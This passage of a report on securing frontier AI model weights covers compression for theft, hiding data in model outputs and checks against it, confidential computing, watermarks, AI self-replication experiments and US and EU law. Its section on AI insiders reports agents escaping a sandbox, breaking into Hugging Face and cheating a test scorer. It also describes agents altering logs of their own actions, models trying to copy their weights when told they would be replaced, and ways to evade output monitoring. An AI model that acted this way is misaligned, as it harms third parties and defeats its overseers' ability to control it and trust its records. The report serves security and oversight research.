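| | 1.15 | 1 billion tokens | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 1 billion tokens | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 50 million tokens | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 50 million tokens | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 50 million tokens | 48.5% |

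The paper's claim of sixteenfold compression with little damage comes from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The reduction from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The repair used only a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the original model.

The larger model did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent after compression, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. Brown and colleagues stress that an existing compression method achieved only 34 percent, but a thief would care more about the drop from the original score. The larger model also received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder or easier to shrink.

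The paper also extrapolates to compression of 100 times or more. The team found that a very small file could closely approximate the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, but they did not fully test the resulting model. Models with numerically similar weights can differ in how well they work.

Some developers already store their models in compressed form, which leaves an attacker less room to shrink them further. Kimi K3 takes about four and a half bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make the file only about four times smaller. In the example above, a fourfold reduction would cut the copying time to about 51 days and give the attacker roughly a 60 percent chance of success. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would still perform well after such compression. Scores on a general knowledge test are a poor guide to performance on long programming tasks, where small errors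 can accumulate.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. Training a model to resist compression increased the size of the compressed file by only 3 to 10 percent. They then considered periodically replacing the weights with different numbers that compute the same function, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily realign the pieces of a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way appeared much harder.

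### Using the weights without reading them

A cap on outgoing data is the main obstacle for an attacker who can already read the weights. Developers can also reduce how many people and programs can read them, for example with the restricted staff interface RAND lists for its third security level.

The interface protects the weights only if it has no serious flaws and nobody can go around it, for instance by logging in as the server's administrator. It works better for people who need only the model's answers, because it can be very narrow, than for researchers who study the model's internal calculations and need much more information. Even a narrow interface may reveal something about the weights. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 study that recovered a model's exact final layer using only the kind of access customers have. One layer cannot run by itself, but developers have to consider what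 someone could learn by combining the answers to many permitted requests.

#### Checking that answers are genuine

An attacker who takes over a server that answers customers can read the weights in its memory without using the staff interface, and can hide parts of them in the answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by checking that the answers match what the model should have produced.

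A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a formula with a known starting value, called a seed. If a trusted copy of the model gets the same question and seed, it should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The service therefore logs every question, answer and seed. A separate server reruns a random sample of the questions with trusted software, and security staff investigate logged answers that differ too much from the rerun.

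Honest answers also differ slightly because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can change with the number of requests a chip handles at once. In the team's experiments, these rounding differences left the choice of token open at only about 2 percent of positions. An attacker who wants to pass the check has to hide data in those choices.

In a simplified version of the analysis, the attacker can choose between two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry about 20 hidden bits. Without any check, a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could hide up to 17 bits in every token, or 17,000 bits in the same answer.

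The team tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real conversations. They calculated the most that an attacker could hide by any method without failing the check. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this was less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. In the earlier example, the attacker could take only 50 megabytes a day. Even if the file were shrunk to one sixteenth of its size, copying it would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years, and free models would probably have overtaken the stolen model by then.

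Checking also takes fairly little compute. The server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is several times faster than generating them one by one, and it needs to check only a sample. Checking can also detect software faults that change a model's answers, which gives developers a second reason to do it.

The method depends on several conditions:

- The attacker cannot alter the checking server or the logs, or predict which answers the server will check.
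- Every message that leaves the data centre answers a recorded question.
- The attacker has no other way out, such as a stolen disk or a signal hidden in the timing of the answers.

The first condition is hard to meet because an attacker who has taken over one group of servers may be able to reach another. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server largely disconnected from other networks, or running it on software from before the attacker arrived. The checking server also needs the weights, so the developer has one more copy to protect.

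If the service sends answers first and checks them later, the system only detects a theft in progress. It could hold answers until they pass the check, but customers would have to wait. The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a hundredfold difference in how much honest traffic a security team might have to examine. Rinberg and colleagues state that the method cannot protect weights on its own.

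### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to stop a server's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges, from reading the weights while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Together with the key-release scheme described earlier, it works as follows:

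1. The Intel processor creates a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts. The cloud company's software never receives the keys to that memory.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and reports its own state.
3. The processor and GPU sign these reports with keys that trace back to their manufacturers. Engineers call this process attestation.
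4. If the reports match what the owner of the weights has approved, the owner's key server releases the decryption key.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. GPUs in the same protected group also encrypt the data they exchange.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan write in *CloakLM* (2026) that the GPU controls which programs may read its memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The second account is more convincing because it explains the design, and Asad and Grunseid did not examine the system's security. If it is right, someone who could read the memory chips directly would get usable weights.

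#### Where the protection ends

Like the matching of Huawei's code in Banbury, attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker copy the weights, the key server will still send the software the key. An attacker could also use such a flaw to hide weights in the model's answers, so a developer still needs the cap and the output checks.

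The protection covers only a limited group of machines. According to Jain and colleagues, it does not extend to the ordinary network connections between racks of servers, and a single unprotected machine in the group breaks the protection. The largest protected group they mention is a full rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. This limit matters for very large models, which may not fit on one server. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's test server have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory combined, slightly too little for Kimi K3.

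Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected processors. Chip makers have generally replied that their products are not meant to stop such attackers. Confidential computing therefore protects weights much better against a cloud company's remote administrators than against a state that can enter the data centre, so a developer that fears states also needs to control the building.

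#### What it costs to run

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced the server's token output by about 1 to 3 percent. With standard software the loss was 30 to 40 percent, and training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent. Both work for Confidential.ai, which is likely to benefit from a low figure, but they also published the unfavourable results.

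The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the data and commands sent to it and between GPUs. In a small test program that sent the GPU about 181 separate commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program sent the commands as one group, protection made each step take only 4 percent longer.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a similar cause and finds that the problem gets worse as GPUs get faster. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on one NVIDIA chip and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the B300 spent more of its time waiting for data. Developers will therefore have to keep adapting their software to new hardware to stay near the 1 to 3 percent loss that Asad and Grunseid achieved.

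A service that pays $35,000 a month for sixteen chips would have to spend about $1,100 more a month on extra capacity to make up for a 3 percent loss, and about $12,000 more to make up for a 26 percent loss. A frontier developer that runs hundreds of thousands of chips would notice even the expense of a 3 percent loss, but that expense is modest compared with the cost of having a model stolen.

Besides costing money, confidential mode disables some standard tools for measuring a program's performance, because they might reveal protected data. Gekker and colleagues list other obstacles, such as managing keys for large numbers of machines and investigating an incident without looking inside the protected area. Different manufacturers' systems also lack a common format for attestation.

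Customers can already rent machines suitable for confidential inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for one type. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential inference for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic for Amazon's cloud. However, they describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and note that most of this work concerns finished models. Training involves equally sensitive material, including saved versions of unreleased models.

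### Dedicated hardware and scrambled memory

A tamper-proof hardware module for weights would go further than today's confidential computing. Banks and governments already use tamper-resistant devices to hold encryption keys, but a key is tiny and a device can use it without releasing it. A module for weights would have to protect terabytes and keep them available for constant calculation. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters, which fill about 58 gigabytes. The module would either have to do the calculations itself or send the weights to another chip through an extremely fast protected connection. No such module exists yet, so its cost and speed are unknown.

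*CloakLM*, by Jain and colleagues, describes a software method that developers could use on existing chips. AI programs normally store weights in long, orderly blocks of memory, so a raw copy of that memory is fairly easy to interpret. The method scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in random order and can rearrange them later. Someone who copies the memory from outside gets the scattered weights without the map that the program running the model uses to find them.

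The team tested the defence by copying a GPU's memory and trying to rebuild the model from the copy. Without the defence, they could recover up to 11 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours, but with it they failed in the same time even when the model filled only 64 megabytes. The defence did not measurably slow normal use of models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, though loading a model took 9 to 36 seconds longer.

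These results show that scrambling defeats attacks that rely on orderly memory. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a new way to reassemble the pieces. The weights also remain unencrypted, and anyone who controls the server's operating system can read the map. Jain and colleagues say they aim to increase the effort an attack requires, and they recommend using the method alongside confidential computing.

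### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can encode a message in a model's weights through changes too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If each copy carries a different message, a developer that finds a stolen copy can work out where it came from. Such a mark might have helped Meta identify which of the researchers with access to LLaMA had leaked it. It would be equally useful for copies that a developer gives to a cloud company, a customer or an escrow agent.

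Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where someone copied the weights. They spread a 128-bit message across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model, which took a tenth of a second on a single GPU. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens and could still read the whole message. They consider watermarking the most attractive of the three defences they studied because it takes little compute and is fairly robust.

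The test was much milder than the theft described in the same paper. A thief who compressed the weights and then repaired them with 50 million to a billion tokens would train the model on roughly 40 to 800 times as much text as the test used, and the compression would already have altered every layer. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the message would survive this or deliberate attempts to remove it.

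To read this kind of watermark, the developer also has to obtain the stolen file. That is easy if the thief publishes the weights, but the developer cannot examine a stolen model that a state runs in secret. Distilling the model produces new weights that do not contain the mark. Watermarks are therefore most likely to deter people who have lawful access and something to lose, such as employees or licensed customers who might otherwise expect to leak a copy anonymously.

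## AI systems that could copy their own weights

A hidden watermark may deter an employee who could lose a job or go to prison for leaking a model, but it would not deter a model from copying its own weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that leading AI control researchers at frontier companies are preoccupied with preventing a capable model from copying its weights to a server the company doesn't control.

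A person who steals weights decides how to use the copy, pays for the machines it runs on, and can be arrested. If a model copied itself to an outside server and ran there, there would be no such person. The developer could retrain or switch off the model on its own machines, but not the copy. The outside server's owner could unplug the server, but might not know what was running on it.

A model only produces output, so running it doesn't give it access to its own weights. To let a model act, developers connect it to a program that carries out the commands it writes, and call the combination an agent. They often confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the company's other systems. The agent could copy its weights only if its commands reached a machine that holds them. It could therefore break out of its sandbox and attack other companies while its weights stayed on the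 developer's servers, where the developer could still shut it down.

### What models are able to do

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into skills that researchers can test separately: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there and keeping it running. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The tasks included passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

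The tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and UK AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could. It also tested each skill separately, whereas a real attempt would require all of them in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. The best models were weaker at the last two stages than at obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but it based this conclusion on models from 2025.

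In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Each target had one easily exploited flaw, no further defences, and chips that could run the model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% |
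| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 33% |

In a separate trial, the team gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its copies continued the chain to Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help.

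The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model because they could not copy their own weights, which customers never have access to. The results show that they can break into a weakly defended machine and set up a model there, but not that they could get their own weights out of their developers' systems, which is the stage that weight security is supposed to prevent.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but anyone can already download those. Some agents in the experiment fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. An open-weight model could therefore spread even if no one had failed to protect a file. Size also affects how easily weights can be copied. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of Kimi K3.

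Developers have given self-replication less importance in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect releases. Neither company is still required to delay a model or protect it better solely because the model scores high on self-replication tests.

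### Whether they would try

Air and colleagues measured only ability, since they instructed the agents to replicate. They cite two earlier studies of whether models are inclined to do so. In 2024 Meinke and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told that they would be replaced. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues put models under operational pressure while giving them control of a group of computers, and more than half tried to replicate. Anthropic's fictional replacement scenarios, mentioned earlier, also suggest such an inclination.

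Researchers contrived these situations, supplying both a threat and a way to avoid it, which rarely occur together in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues also find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could bias the results in either direction. A model might misbehave because it is acting out what it takes to be fiction, or behave well because it thinks it is being tested. Such experiments can show that a model sometimes tries to copy itself, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

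Some evidence comes from outside such scenarios. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model used internally at OpenAI left notes, apparently for its future versions, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Leaving notes is very different from copying weights, but the model did this during actual use rather than in a fictional scenario about replacement.

A model could copy itself without any desire to survive. If it was running out of time to finish a task, it could keep working through a copy on another machine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also took drastic steps for an ordinary goal.

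### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet from their sandbox on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

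OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not intended for messaging, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

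Some agents risked ruining their own runs with experiments whose results would help the other agents. That is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, although the end of one run leaves the model's weights intact. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

#### What the reports conclude about weights

Neither report describes an agent copying a model's weights. The Record adds that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. A hidden change to a popular model could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

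The risk to weights on OpenAI's own systems is harder to assess. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over a group of computers in OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with credentials for services that manage secrets and access rights. In its account of the intrusion, OpenAI does not state whether any weights were stored on those computers or whether the credentials could have given access to weights. METR's investigation does not resolve this, because it covered only events up to 13 July and excluded the extent of the security compromise.

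The lack of any reported copying is moderately reassuring, because OpenAI had outside security experts and a strong reason to look for missing weights, and the agents' known goals did not require the weights. But a reader cannot tell whether the agents were unable to get the weights or did not try.

The agents also had some internet access for eleven days before OpenAI received the alert that led to their shutdown. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 takes only hours on a fast connection. The agents' improvised connections may have been far slower, but the agents would still have had enough time to copy the weights if they had reached them.

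By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the running copies it knew of in the research model's family and locked down the weights. Six days later it reported finding and shutting down another saved version. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI has since announced that it is "further controlling access to model weights", without giving details. The late discovery shows how hard it is for a developer to account for every copy of its own model, even in an emergency.

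### AI systems as insiders

Like a dishonest employee, an AI agent that works on a developer's code starts with legitimate access. Caps on outgoing data, narrow interfaces to the weights and confidential computing hinder copying by an agent just as well as copying by a person.

Security measures that rely on a person's fears or past do not carry over to AI systems. A developer cannot check a model's criminal record or threaten it with prison, and guards at the door cannot stop a model that is already running inside the facility. However, a developer can monitor and test an AI agent more closely than an employee, by recording every command it gives, repeating the same test thousands of times and reading much of its written reasoning.

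#### When the approvers are copies of one model

Two-person approval depends on the two people deciding independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of approving a theft, the chance that both approve it is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of the same model replace them and always reach the same decision, the chance stays at 1 percent. A company also cannot assume that one copy will report another. In the Hugging Face incident, METR looked at 533 agents that had been active in the shared channel before the attack, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

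The same problem affects code. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of computing power OpenAI devotes to writing its own AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. A model that writes the program guarding the weights could leave a flaw in it, deliberately or by mistake. If the same model also writes the tests and reviews the changes, it may overlook the flaw again or keep hiding it. Signing the code would then prove only that nobody had changed it since the review.

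Records can also become unreliable. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's data had altered the record of some of their own actions, in what appeared to be small experiments. Agents that could alter a service's logs in this way would defeat the output checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose. There were so many records that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account.

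These weaknesses appear when AI systems run the defences, so a developer can limit them by reserving a few tasks for people, such as holding the keys to the weights, approving changes to the code around them, and controlling the outgoing data cap from a separate network. This would slow the developer down. People also can't carefully read all the code that AI systems now produce, so the approach is practical only if the program that guards the weights stays small.

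#### Noticing and stopping

OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, alarms for unusually large data transfers, and automated monitoring of agents' reasoning that can call staff at any hour. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

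Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI had also missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, for instance, staff traced suspicious network activity to the test but advised that it did not need to stop, a decision that more alarms would not have changed. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

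### What a copy would need to keep running

Outside the developer's systems, a copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need sixteen chips, which would cost about $35,000 a month to rent at the price assumed earlier. The copy would need that money and an identity that satisfied the cloud provider. It could try to take over someone else's machines instead, but the owner would probably notice that such expensive chips had stopped doing their usual work.

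At the same rate, a model that fits on one chip would cost about $2,200 a month to run, and it would be easier to hide. It would also be less capable, so for now the cheapest models to spread are not the most dangerous. An agent could avoid the cost of chips by copying only its program and instructions and using the developer's service through stolen accounts. The developer could stop it by closing those accounts.

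A person might also choose to host the copy, perhaps for profit. The host would possess the weights much as a thief does, and the police could pursue the host in the usual way.

Copies would spread only if they multiplied faster than defenders shut them down. Suppose defenders have a 10 percent chance of finding and shutting down each copy on any given day. The number of copies then tends to grow only if each copy makes, on average, more than 0.1 working copies a day. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in about 6 percent of attempts at the third step of a chain. At that rate, each copy would have to attack nearly two machines a day. Real machines are usually better defended than the ones in the experiments, and every failed attack gives defenders another chance to notice.

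## Laws and government measures on weight security

A US court sentenced Linwei Ding for taking Google's files, but no federal law had told Google how well to protect them. The same gap exists for model weights at the end of 2026. Someone who steals them commits a crime almost everywhere, while a developer's duty to guard them is recent and varies from place to place. These are the main laws that create such a duty:

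| Law | Who it binds | What it demands for weights | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer a very powerful general-purpose model in the EU, normally one trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Adequate security for the model and the place that holds it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publishing a security plan and following it | $1 million per violation |
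| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The European code of practice

The AI Act does not define adequate security. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details for developers that choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

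A signatory to the code first writes down which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attacker the signatory should expect. This is close to the aim of RAND's third security level, SL3. The code does not name state attackers, but a signatory that publicly calls state hackers a national security problem would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them.

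An appendix then lists security measures. Among other things, the developer should:

- keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and protect them during use, for example with confidential computing
- limit and review access to the weights through software
- screen staff who could reach the weights
- confine models so that they cannot easily copy themselves out
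- have outsiders test the defences

The developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security duties end once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, including for false answers. In 2026 it requested information on security practices. Anthropic's admission in August that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated insiders would be an obvious subject for further questions. Whether such a gap breaks the law will remain unclear until the Commission or a court decides a case.

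The Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market. It is less clear how far it applies to a model that an American developer uses only internally, which may be the developer's most capable model.

### Disclosure laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, expressly covers unreleased weights. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring them without permission. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply while promising and doing little. Breaking those promises carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

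The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that found a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to report it on that ground alone. The European code would require it to report the same theft within five days.

New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. California does not require developers to hire an outside auditor to check their security claims. Illinois's SB 315 addresses audits.

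Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a national disclosure law in 2025, saying that it would "codify what many major developers are already doing". Arnold agrees that disclosure is useful but thinks it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. He argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

Events since then partly support his view. Anthropic disclosed a weakness in August 2026, and critics were still calling its protection inadequate in December. The disclosure did give those critics something specific to cite, which they lack for companies that disclose less.

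### Weights as an export

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about nine and a half months to do that much training. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries.

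The rule did not restrict open weights, because American export controls generally do not cover published information. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen with every strong open release. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, would have exempted any weaker American model.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

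In 2026 the department turned to letters addressed to single companies. The order that made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was one of these "is-informed" letters. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access to them. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in the Straits Times article *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

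The letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two of the letter's claims novel: that an AI model is an item subject to export control, and that giving someone access to it is an export. Traditional controls deal with things that cross a border, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights stay in the United States while people around the world use the model's capabilities.

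The restriction also applied inside Anthropic, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. He did not list any commitment about how the company stores its weights.

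An export rule can stop a developer from sending weights to a risky data centre abroad, but it does much less to prevent theft, because thieves do not comply with licensing requirements.

### Pressure for a federal rule

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get the companies' model weights illegally, and details of their defences. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the letters, and no public reply to Khanna from any of them is known.

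Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, but his party was in the minority when he wrote, so he could only ask for information. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. From January their committee chairs can subpoena documents, which would be a better way to learn about attempted thefts than waiting for companies to disclose them voluntarily.

Anne Neuberger called in December for requirements on developers, when the government's policy was still voluntary. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order concerns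 what a model can do and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further, though none had passed by early December:

- S. 5601, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, deals with weight theft most directly. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that large AI suppliers to the Pentagon would have to describe their measures against theft and recertify them at least every 90 days. They would also report known or suspected thefts, and would have 72 hours to do so if national security were at acute risk.
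- The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first.
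- The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

S. 5601 would apply to companies that have Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. It would require them to report on their security but would not set a minimum level of security. A developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would have no duty of its own under the bill.

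In a report on Chinese AI models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and punishing illicit extraction. Most of the report's five findings, however, concern the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy and the resulting dependence and risks. Only one deals with Chinese developers' extraction of abilities from American models, which does not require stealing weights.

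In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### How other industries enforce security

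Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals already have to meet security rules that partly protect other people. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared such rules for RAND to see what a standard for AI developers would need. They concluded that a working system has clear requirements, independent checks, consequences for companies that fail them, and a regulator with enough authority, staff and expertise. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

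Without enough checks, organisations can neglect security rules, as happened in American health care. In the early years of its data security rules, the health department mostly let organisations assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had only 60 investigators. Defence contractors also used to vouch for their own security, until an audit in 2019 found that some had not introduced a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

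The programme for chemical sites applied only to those that held certain quantities of dangerous substances. It set 18 security goals and let each site propose how to meet them, subject to the government's approval. This flexibility helped unusual sites. A university that stored chemicals in one building, for example, could control access to that building instead of fencing in the whole campus. But the government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it.

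Nuclear regulators have the strongest sanction, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence and the regulator can suspend or revoke it. They concentrate inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. Regulators in all these fields seldom use their harshest penalties. They usually give a company a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them, and the threat of a harsher penalty makes the deadline credible.

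Mitch and colleagues could not establish which system produced the best security, because companies publish little about their breaches. Their evidence is therefore more useful for working out how to get companies to follow rules than for judging whether the rules prevent theft.

#### A possible regime for AI developers

The RAND team sketches a possible mandatory standard. Congress would give an institute in the Department of Commerce the power to set and enforce it. Developers would register their models, and the institute would sort them by the amount of computing used in training. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face the strictest rules, which would combine fixed controls at roughly SL3 with broader goals, reaching up to SL4, for stopping attacks by states. Government hackers would test the defences, inspectors would visit, and employees could report violations in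 confidence.

A developer that failed would get perhaps 30 days to correct a critical fault and 90 for a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, capped at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. The institute could also halt the training or deployment of a model, which a company racing its rivals might fear more than the fine.

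The team also describes weaker alternatives. The government could make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, or developers could certify each other through an industry body. Both would impose less on companies, but a developer could avoid the sales condition by giving up government sales, and certification by not joining the industry body.

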